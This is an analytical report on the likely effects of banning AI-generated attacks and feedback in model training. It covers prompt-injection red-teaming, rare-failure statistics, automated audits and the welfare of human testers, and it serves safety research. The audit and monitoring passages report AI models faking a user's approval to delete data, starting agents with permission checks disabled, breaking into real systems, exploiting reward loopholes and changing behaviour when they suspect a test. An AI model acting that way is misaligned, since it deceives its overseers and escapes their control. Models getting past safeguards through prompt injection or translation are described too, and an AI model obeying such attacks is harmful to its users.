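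People and AI can also arrive at similar ideas independently. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a new class of direct prompt injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks from their late-2025 contest into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy has the same name as the class OpenAI describes. Contestants used it in nearly 14,000 entries, and about 4% worked. The targets and settings were too different to compare the rates directly. Still, people seem to have had the basic idea without GPT-Red, so its larger contribution may have been to produce many effective versions.

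### Turning a flaw into training data

After testers find a flaw, the developer has to train the model to resist it. If an assistant obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations, one successful attack is enough to prove the flaw exists and to check for it in later versions. But if the developer trains only on that attack and a few close copies, the assistant may learn to reject their wording and still obey instructions hidden in a different invitation.

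Nasr and colleagues found this problem in models trained on fixed sets of attacks. Attacks on one of them, Meta SecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time on a standard test but 96% of the time when the attacker adapted to the model. In earlier research on image recognition, training likewise gave meaningful protection only when a program kept searching for stronger attacks as the model learned.

A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues suggests the same for language models. They trained defenders against three AI attackers: an ordinary model, an ordinary model that could test its drafts, and one that learned through self-play. The defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and became the most resistant. Human attackers can adapt too, but the developer would have to wait for them. Dziemian and colleagues' contest took three weeks, so ten such contests, each against a newly trained version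 of the model, would take more than half a year.

Human attacks can be cheap. The contest paid less than $5 in prize money per successful attack, although that excludes the organizers' costs and many hours of unpaid work. But many attacks would be of little use for training a strong model. One participant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios. Successful attacks on weak models also tended to fail against strong ones. In a sample of attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an openly available Chinese model, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

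A developer therefore needs successful attacks on its own latest model, and these become scarcer as the model improves. At the contest's 0.5% success rate for Opus, collecting 10,000 successful attacks would take 2 million attempts, more than seven times the number made in the whole contest. If each attempt took five minutes and testers earned $90 an hour, the median advertised rate for red-teaming, the work would take about 167,000 hours and cost $15 million. A frontier developer could afford that, but if training then cut the success rate to 0.05%, the next 10,000 successful attacks would cost $150 million and take more than 900 working years. These figures are probably too high for a good team, because skilled testers would need fewer attempts than the average contestant and could share ideas, but the cost would still rise as the model improved.

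A stronger model is also harder for an AI attacker to break, but the developer can give the attacker more computing power instead of recruiting more people. The developer can also feed the attacker's results straight into training. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it concentrates on the attacks that still defeat the current version of its browser agent. In its GPT-Red announcement, the company argues that human red-teaming exercises can't produce enough attacks, or varied enough ones, for such training. The contest data support this, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that tests it.

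Developers can also combine the two approaches. After human testers found gaps in DALL-E 3's safeguards, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on theirs and used the larger set for testing. A middle ban would allow this because the prompts were used only as tests, but it would not allow training on them. A broad ban would forbid both uses. Developers could still use ordinary code to change the names, dates or layout of a human attack. This would produce more attacks but probably not enough variety, since Meta SecAlign relied partly on such fixed rules to generate its training attacks.

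### What the results for GPT-5.6 prove

GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injection much better than earlier models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On the company's hardest direct-injection test, it failed one-sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. In the rebuilt contest, which used indirect injections, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. After staff corrected a grading error, none of the human attacks from the original contest worked. OpenAI also reports that the model kept its general abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

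The 0.05% figure is the least informative of these, because GPT-Red also wrote attacks used to train the model. Wallace and colleagues set a harder test by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and keeping the stronger half for evaluation. They also held some datasets and all of agentic coding out of training. On these tests, resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. In Gray Swan's outside test, which allowed fifteen attempts per scenario, the attack success rate against Sol was 27%, so the model was more vulnerable to some attacks than its score against GPT-Red suggests.

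These results do not measure how much a ban would reduce safety, because the model from four months earlier had probably trained on AI-written attacks too. OpenAI began using GPT-Red's precursors with GPT-5.3, according to its announcement, or with GPT-5.2, according to the technical paper. The sixfold improvement therefore partly reflects the change from a weaker AI attacker to a stronger one, along with every other change OpenAI made in those months.

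Neither the paper nor its appendices include a model trained on human attacks alone. The closest is GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained to resist attacks, but without a strong automated attacker. When GPT-Red used a class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had found, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The gap is large, but GPT-5.6 is also a newer model, and it had trained against the same kind of attacker used in the test.

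A developer could measure the loss by training one copy of a model on human attacks and another on GPT-Red's, with the same budget for each, and then having new human testers and an unfamiliar AI attacker try to break both. Without such an experiment, the argument that a ban would make models easier to hijack rests on human attacks being scarce, fixed training sets failing, and self-play having an advantage over weaker AI attackers. The argument is fairly strong for prompt injection but weaker for jailbreaks and long conversations, where GPT-Red had less training and people may have more to add.

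Developers could also make up for weaker training by limiting what an agent can do. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that prevent untrusted text from controlling the agent's actions. Nasr and colleagues left some designs of this kind out of their tests because most of their chosen attacks would certainly have failed. But these designs suit only some tasks. If an assistant plans all its actions before it opens any email, a stranger's message can't make it take a new action, but the assistant also can't act on a legitimate request in an email. Under a middle or broad ban, a developer might therefore have to choose between a less useful agent and one that is easier to hijack.

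## How much testing does it take to catch rare harms?

Many harms come up by chance in ordinary use rather than through deliberate attacks such as prompt injection. A model might give sound advice about a medicine thousands of times and then tell one person to double the dose. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, so a failure that affects one user in a million each week would affect 1,200 people a week. People testing at random would need more than a century of working time to find that failure before release, though they could find it much faster if they knew where to look.

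### The sample size for a one-in-a-million failure

Let p be the chance that one test produces the failure and n the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of them produces it is (1 − p)^n. A developer that wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once needs

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and when p is small the bottom is very close to −p, so

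n ≈ 3/p

The table applies this to several failure rates, with five minutes per test and 1,800 hours in a working year.

| Failure rate | Users affected each week | Tests needed | Testers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 | 1.4 working years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 300,000 | 14 working years |
| 1 in a million | 1,200 | 3 million | 139 working years |

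The testing in the last row takes as much work as having three people compare each of a million pairs of short answers. A frontier developer could afford that, but it would have to assemble thousands of testers for each new version of the model. The table also counts a user's whole week as one test. If a typical user has 20 conversations a week, the failure occurs in one conversation in 20 million, and finding it would take 60 million tests and almost 2,800 working years.

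By the same formula, a developer that finds no failures in 10,000 test conversations can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If each user has one conversation a week, a failure rate just under that would still affect almost 360,000 people a week.

Mistakes in judging the results, whether by humans or AI, add to the work. A tester who notices only half of the failures has to run twice as many tests. A tester who wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 will raise 3,000 false alarms in 3 million tests, alongside about three real failures, and someone will have to separate the two.

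### Why search beats random testing

Real failures cluster in particular kinds of conversation. Suppose users' conversations fall into 10,000 equally common kinds, and a failure occurs in 1% of conversations of just one kind. The overall failure rate is one in a million. A team that tried 1,000 of the kinds, 3,000 times each, would run the full 3 million tests and still have a 90% chance of missing the kind that contains the failure. If the team did test that kind, it would see the failure about 30 times.

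Small changes in the wording of a request can matter as much as its subject. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. It had a 28% chance when asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". A tester who used only the first wording would have judged the model safe.

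Clustering helps testers who can guess where the failures are. If one in 1,000 of a skilled tester's attempts exposes a problem, 250 hours of work gives a 95% chance of finding it, however rarely ordinary users run into it. Automated search has the same advantage. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that kept altering its most promising prompts and discarded repetitive ones. With equal numbers of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the program found 47 confirmed flaws and human experts found 12. The gap would presumably have been wider if both had worked for the same number of hours. But the experiment covered only one model and six categories of flaw that the researchers had chosen in advance.

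A developer deciding whether to delay a release needs to know how often users will encounter a failure, and searching for failures does not reveal this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

### Estimating rare failures from small samples

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request may get a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak, and collected 10,000 answers per request from each model. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also responded harmfully to 1.6% with one answer but reached only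 64% with 10,000, so testing one answer per request would have missed this difference between the models.

People would have needed about 145 working years to read the 3.13 million answers from each model, so the researchers used an AI judge. At this scale, even a judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000 would report harmful answers to 63% of the requests given to a model that never produced any. The real error rate was probably lower, because the judge flagged answers to only 18% of the requests given to one model, Olmo-3-7B.

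Angell and colleagues then estimated the same rates from far fewer answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collected k answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if it is not, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the unsafe version's. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The developer would need to sample 30,000 answers from the original model for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. In the experiments, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers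 rarely have. The researchers tried it only on single questions to small models that do not reason before answering.

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from many different requests. They start by measuring each test request's chance of producing the harmful output. Most of these chances are tiny, but the highest one tends to rise predictably as the number of requests grows. Say the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10^−4 chance of producing the output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−3 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The method assumes that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 10^−2.25 (0.6%) for 10,000 requests and 10^−1.69 (2%) for 100,000. Formally, the researchers fit a straight line to the ten riskiest requests,

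log(1/n) = aψ + b, with ψ = −log(−log p)

where p is a request's chance of producing the output, 1/n is the share of requests at least that risky, and a and b are the fitted constants.

The researchers tested their forecasts on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high because it gives developers false reassurance.

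Jones and colleagues' longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in requests. Because of the cost, they did not test the method on a millionfold increase, such as going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

Both methods could make human-only testing more practical. Jones and colleagues had an AI model write their requests, but people could write 1,000 in about 83 hours at five minutes each. Ordinary code could then calculate the model's probability of producing a particular dangerous sentence without an AI judge. For harms without a fixed wording, people could read the 500 answers to each request in about 42 hours. A broad ban might still prohibit the deliberately unsafe model if regulators counted it as an AI attacker rather than a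 testing tool.

### Automated audits

An automated audit tests how a model behaves over a whole conversation or task. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, one AI model plays the user and simulates any software tools, while another scores the transcript for behavior such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a test in which 181 scenarios, two auditor models and three judges produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each model tested. According to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026), Anthropic released version 3.0 in May 2026 and handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

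Version 3.0 also incorporates Bloom, a tool that measures one behavior in depth. A researcher describes the behavior, and AI models invent the scenarios, act them out and score the results. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for four behaviors, with 300 conversations per model for each behavior. They designed and ran these 19,200 conversations in only a few days. The best AI judge ranked transcripts much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. But this comparison covered only 40 transcripts, and the researchers had already refined the judge's instructions by studying its mistakes.

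They also gave models ten different quirks through hidden instructions, and Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from ordinary ones. It failed on the tenth quirk, self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself just as often. The results also depended on which model played the user. GPT-5 barely drew out one quirk that other models exposed easily in that role.

These audits are much smaller than the 3 million tests in the table. Finding no failures in 300 conversations rules out only failure rates above 1%. Anthropic's internal audit is larger, with 2,300 sessions per model drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to the summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Finding no failures in 2,300 sessions would rule out rates above 0.13%, but only for situations like those in the scenarios. Audits find rare behavior mainly because people write scenarios meant to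 provoke it. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well."

People could run an audit of this size themselves. At an hour per session, 2,300 sessions would take 58 people one week. Human testers would struggle to simulate software tools convincingly, and they could not repeat the audit every time another team changed the model. But a developer under a broad ban could still run one before each major release.

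AI has a much larger advantage in reading records of real work. Anthropic's automated monitoring of its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 caught the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation from the user. In fewer than 0.001% of outputs, it tried to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. To have a 95% chance of seeing one such case, people would have to read at least 300,000 outputs, which would take 14 working years. A broad ban would permit this monitoring, but the developer would learn of the problem only after people had started using the model.

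Automated review also misses incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-led search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The search found three cases but overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic found that set a few weeks later while gathering material for an outside evaluator. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. This wider search found nothing else as serious. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 426 working years to review those 9.2 million.

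Anthropic's staff caught a different problem by reading transcripts during the training of Mythos 5.1. Some computer-use exercises were rewarding destructive actions. A full check found that about half of these exercises either encouraged cheating or made it possible. Earlier checks had missed this, partly because Anthropic had run them with weaker models that could not find the loopholes.

Models also behave differently if they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2's internal activity suggested such a suspicion had influenced a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Petri's developers had tried to solve this by making scenarios more realistic, and Claude models then voiced suspicion about half as often. But the new scenarios also made opportunities for misconduct harder to spot,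 and some models missed them, so those tests revealed less. Human testers would write more natural messages than an AI playing a user, but would find it harder to invent consistent replies from a dozen software tools.

### Harms that nobody listed

Most automated tests start from a list of harms. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automated red-teaming beats people only within such a list, because searching the list more thoroughly does not reveal missing entries. Gaikwad adds that English-speaking teams in a few countries write most of the lists, so they leave out the same groups of people each time.

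In medicine, for example, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, a disparity that more readings from light-skinned people could not have revealed.

Gaikwad tested part of the argument on Llama-3.1-8B with 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set. In English, the model gave no unsafe answers. When a program translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the model gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. Gaikwad calculates a 0.0013 probability that a gap this large would occur by chance, but that calculation treats the 375 requests as independent when they are the same 75 in five languages. An AI judge labeled the answers, and no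 native speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Still, the model gave more unsafe answers in each of the five languages than in English.

The experiment supports the claim that English tests leave out people who speak other languages, but not the claim that automation can't discover what is missing. It used HarmBench's existing harms, so it found no new kind of harm. People decided to test those languages, but the experiment was almost entirely automated and took two hours on an ordinary computer.

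Other automated tools also depend on a person to choose the target. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an AI attacker that improved even at attacks with goals it had not practiced, but people still had to name each goal. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* builds its scenarios from a behavior that someone has described. A developer could ask an AI model to suggest harms missing from a list, and today's models would probably suggest some good ones. Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if an AI attacker working from an English-centered list found local harms as often as people who live with them, but cites no experiment that makes this comparison.

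Developers also learn about harms their tests missed from complaints and news reports after release. These reports may explain part of the progress since 2023, when researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating their requests, although the models and tests differ too much for a close comparison. But Gaikwad notes that public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. They are unlikely to include a farmer who follows bad pesticide advice in Yoruba.

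A rule requiring human testers would not correct the pattern by itself, because the same companies would choose whom to hire. Gaikwad cites research showing that testers tend to catch the failures their background prepares them to expect. A thousand English-speaking contractors would therefore share many blind spots, and a smaller group with the right knowledge could do better. For one test set, 155 experts from African countries wrote requests in their own fields, and the results suggested that English-centered tests overstate how safe models are in other languages. If each expert had worked a full week, they would have spent 6,200 hours in total, about 2% of the time needed for the 3 million random tests.

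Specialists also miss errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares how well human experts and AI models find errors in scientific test questions. In one case, the official solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five AI models noticed this, but the experts did not. In another, an expert added a formatting rule that the question did not need. These were mistakes in tests, not harmful answers, but a specialist could miss a similar flaw in a safety test.

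People are most useful for deciding what to test, while AI can run the tests across far more combinations of language and subject. For a 95% chance of catching a one-in-1,000 failure in each of 50 languages, a developer needs 150,000 tests, or about seven person-years of human work. Covering 20 specialist fields in each language would take 3 million tests and 139 person-years, and require testers such as Yoruba-speaking pharmacists. AI could run all of these tests quickly, but its judgments would be least trustworthy in the languages where the fewest people could check them.

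Under a middle ban, a pharmacist in Lagos could describe a dangerous misunderstanding about a local medicine, and an AI model could test a thousand versions of it in several languages. Under a broad ban, people would have to write and judge every version. Regulators would also have to decide whether a machine translation of the pharmacist's question counted as an AI-written attack. If it did, the developer would need a human translator for every language, and would probably test only the most widely spoken languages.

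## What would the work do to the people who did it?

Some people who rate or provoke harmful output report guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. A middle or broad ban would require many more people to do this work, and nobody knows how many would suffer lasting harm. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who remove abusive posts from social media, and the few studies of people who train or attack AI models are small. Employers could prevent some of the harm, though some protections would slow the work or leave the worst subjects untested.

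### Reading abuse and inventing it

Most ratings, such as comparing two answers about a smoke alarm, are harmless to make. But a model also has to learn what to refuse, so some raters would have to read two descriptions of a rape, or two racist tirades, and decide which is worse. They would have to read closely, because the difference may be in one sentence.

Red-teamers have to provoke such output themselves. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how a tester takes on the persona of, say, a sex trafficker, invents a plan this person might use against the model, and judges the model's response. The paper quotes one red-teamer's suggested motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Before starting, the tester may also have to study how real abusers talk.

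Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot will help an adult win a child's trust to abuse the child. A rater reads the finished conversation, but a red-teamer has to imagine what the abuser would ask, work out why the model refused and write a more persuasive version, and may do this for an hour. If the attack works, the red-teamer has done the job well and has also caused the model to write something repellent.

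Psychologists use the term moral injury for the distress of doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's moral code. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) found signs of it among red-teamers, including one who had immersed themselves in white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language. Being better at breaking a model could make these workers feel worse about themselves.

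Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that taking an active part can do harm that watching does not. Their evidence comes from other fields. Among US veterans with similar exposure to violence, those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than those who had not. Some actors have taken on the symptoms of the patients they played. The closest comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. They showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her. That experiment measured stress at the time, not lasting illness, and killing in war is too unlike typing to a chatbot to indicate how large the effect would be. Inventing abuse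 plausibly does more damage than reading it, but Pendse and colleagues collected no new data to test this.

### The health of content moderators

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. On a standard questionnaire about the previous week, 24.4% reported moderate to severe distress, and about a third scored high enough to suggest clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the questionnaire's 40-point scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Seeing it even less often made little further difference.

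The high response rate makes this survey more reliable than the earlier anonymous online surveys, in which 34.6% reported moderate to severe distress. Those surveys may have attracted the people with the most complaints. But this survey has no comparison group of similar people in other jobs. Cause and effect could also run both ways, since people who are already distressed may find more of the content distressing.

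*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with PTSD. A Spanish court has ruled that work caused a moderator's mental illness, and Meta has settled a lawsuit that accused it of failing to protect moderators. Cases like these show that the work can lead to serious illness, but not how often it does.

They also only suggest what AI raters would suffer. Moderators often look at images and videos of real victims, and they may have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and make thousands in a shift. A rater who reads text has more time and knows the model made it up, which may help. But a moderator can remove a post once it clearly breaks a rule, while a rater comparing two answers has to read both to the end. Only 29% of the moderators in the survey saw distressing content daily, whereas a rater assigned to safety training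 could see it for most of the day. Raters for image and video models would see much the same things as moderators.

### People who have trained and tested AI

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labeled them to help train a filter for ChatGPT. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail, according to TIME's 2023 investigation, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content*. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) reports that the lowest-paid workers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour.

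All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one called it torture. Four interviews cannot show how common such reactions were, but they show that reading text alone can cause them. The filter these workers helped build could spare other people from reading similar passages. If a ban stopped developers from using such filters to score answers in training, people would again have to do some of that reading.

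Anthropic's early red-teamers fared much better. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on the company's models. They chose their own topics and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, so they worked as both red-teamers and raters. The paper reports that the workers generally enjoyed the task and did not experience significant negative emotions.

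The published well-being scores, however, come from 15 people who reviewed finished transcripts. In 49 surveys, they rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), with averages of 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 1.73 for attentive. These reviewers had good conditions. Anthropic paid them at least $20 an hour, let them skip a transcript after a preview, and gave them a chat channel with the researchers and one another. They could also stop if they disliked the task, so the scores may leave out the people it affected most. Among the attackers, about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. A developer that needed far more attacks could not rely only on people who liked the work.

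In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans who had attended regional universities, which many employers look down on, to spend 45 minutes making chatbots insult people like them. Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after. The average increase was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of participants would have become more distressed. Participants also thought less well of their group's standing afterward, though their personal self-esteem did not change significantly.

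Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that the future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short, and many valued the chance to protect others from biased AI. None later reported lasting distress. The study had no control group, so some of the increase could come from doing a tiring task while being watched. The insults were much milder than the material in a test for child abuse or torture, but they concerned the participants' own lives. To catch problems that others miss, developers may recruit testers from groups a model might harm, which would expose those testers to the same kind of insult.

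Zhang and colleagues' survey of 67 content workers is less alarming. On average, the workers rated their sleep between fair and good and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. But only nine of them did red-teaming, and most had full-time jobs with access to professional support. In interviews and written answers, some described guilt that continued after work or being unable to watch violent television, and one said the job meant "scarring" their brain for money.

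Working conditions can add to the strain. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. They concluded that testing generative AI carries more severe psychological risks than testing ordinary software. Red teams were usually smaller than the teams defending the product, and companies often brought them in just before release, when fixing a flaw was expensive. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win. Under these conditions, a tester may spend days producing disturbing material and then see the company ignore it.

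In January 2025, six workers sued Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, in California. They alleged that the company had them write disturbing prompts about violence and child abuse without adequate protection. Their allegations concern AI training itself, so they are closer than the moderators' cases to the work a ban would require.

### Which protections work

Limits on hours have the most support, though the evidence is indirect. Daily exposure is linked to distress among moderators, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who worked longer without a break slept worse. The correlation was 0.43, so unbroken hours account for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. The red-teamers in their survey typically spent 15 hours a week on such content, in stretches of an hour and a half.

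A limit like this would require more people. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 hours of red-teaming on disturbing subjects in a year. If each person did 1,800 hours of it, the developer would need about 56 people. If each person did 15 hours a week for 50 weeks, it would need about 133, and it would have to find them other work or pay them for the remaining hours.

Some of the studies reviewed in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) found that blurring images and similar filters reduced moderators' negative feelings without making the moderators less efficient. Such filters don't help with text, because a rater has to read a sentence to judge it. Red-teamers may get more help from prepared prompts. One told Zhang and colleagues that using a list was reassuring because "I didn't come up with this." Under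 a broad ban, the red-teamers' colleagues would have to write that list, which would shift the burden to them.

The evidence for counseling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's well-being service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Users and non-users did not differ significantly in general distress. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, perhaps because they avoided speaking openly or because distress made them more suspicious. Gillespie and colleagues note that low use of a counseling service does not prove that workers are well, since stigma, performance targets and fear of losing a job can keep people away.

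Savio and colleagues studied 311 moderators in a program of training sessions meant to build resilience. The moderators worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company that also employed the researchers. Their average secondary trauma score barely changed over about a year, from 21.1 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly. The program may have prevented worse outcomes, but the study had no control group, and TaskUs screens applicants for their ability to cope. Only 131 of the 311 completed the last survey, and if the most distressed had quit, the average would understate the group's trauma.

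Letting people refuse a subject is probably the simplest protection. Anthropic encouraged its crowdworkers to stay within their own tolerance for risk. But if most testers avoid prompts about child abuse, the developer learns little about how its model handles them. Under a broad ban, the developer couldn't have an AI attacker test the subject instead. It would have to rely on the few people willing to do it, and they would get the most exposure.

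Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing from actors, who use routines to step out of a role after a performance and talk with others about how it felt. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile for attacks and meet colleagues afterward. This would cost little, but no one has yet shown that it works for red-teamers. Nondisclosure agreements could also limit what red-teamers discuss, though Pendse and colleagues think the agreements may not cover a worker's feelings about the job.

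### How much of the harm a ban would add

Developers that use AI feedback have not freed people from this work. *Locating Risk* (2025) points out that as AI takes over routine labeling, the remaining human tasks involve more hate speech, trauma and simulated abuse. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) required its researchers to read AI-generated accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm to check their results, and it warns that people who review automated attacks face exposure similar to that of people who write them. Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation will make the remaining workers less visible and draw money away from their care.

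Still, the total amount of exposure matters. Suppose 5% of a million answers are disturbing. If people rate every answer once, they read 50,000 disturbing answers. If an AI judge rates them and staff check 10,000, staff read at most 10,000 disturbing answers, even if every answer they check is disturbing. Automation would concentrate the harm in a smaller group, which a developer could do more to protect.

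Some workers also want these jobs. The Communications Workers of America report that US data workers value flexible and accessible work, although the union criticizes the lack of mental health protections. Spence and DeMarco's survey included 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, and half of them said the change had improved their well-being. A ban on AI feedback would create more such jobs. But people can only agree to the work if they know what it involves. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) reports that moderators spent years looking at the worst of social media without being told they were helping to train AI.

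Critics of the industry can fairly reply that low pay and poor care are employers' choices. If the 100,000 hours of attacks cost $90 an hour, giving workers an hour of paid rest for every hour of exposure would raise the cost from $9 million to $18 million. A frontier developer could afford that. But suppliers compete on price and speed, so workers' groups have pressed for common standards. In 2025, unions from several countries formed a global alliance of content moderators, and The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) argues that multinational companies should be accountable for data workers' well-being. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 workers in six countries have studied their own workplaces with their colleagues.

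A law that required human feedback could also limit exposure and provide independent counseling. These protections would prevent some of the harm, but probably not all. Kim and colleagues screened out vulnerable applicants, had people trained in counseling watch for distress, and let participants stop at any time with full pay, but distress still rose sharply within 45 minutes.

### Images that testers may not create

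Testers could commit a crime by running some tests. A tester would normally check whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse imagery by trying to make it do so. In the UK, making or possessing such an image is a crime even if it is AI-generated. US federal law also bans realistic images of this kind and, as of 2025, had no general exception for safety testing.

The UK government moved to change this in November 2025 with an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. The government also planned to have experts design safeguards to prevent leaks and support the researchers' well-being. Such an exception protects only authorized testers, so a developer could not hand the work to thousands of contractors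 around the world.

Without authorization, a developer can check that a filter blocks a request before the model generates an image, but not what the model would generate if the filter failed. The developer can also search the training data for illegal images, but even without them, a model might combine what it learned from lawful pictures of children and from adult pornography.

Using an AI attacker would not solve the legal problem, because the company would still have created the image, but it could reduce the number of people who see it. Unclear instructions also expose contractors to legal trouble. TIME reported that in early 2022 Sama collected 1,400 images for OpenAI, some of which showed child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. Sama soon ended its contracts with OpenAI, months ahead of schedule.

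### More people with dangerous access

Testers often need a version of a model without its usual safeguards to find out what a terrorist could learn from it. They may receive detailed instructions for making a pathogen or a nerve agent, and they learn which attacks get past the developer's defenses. An AI judge could read the same instructions and report only a score, although an expert would still have to check some of the instructions for accuracy.

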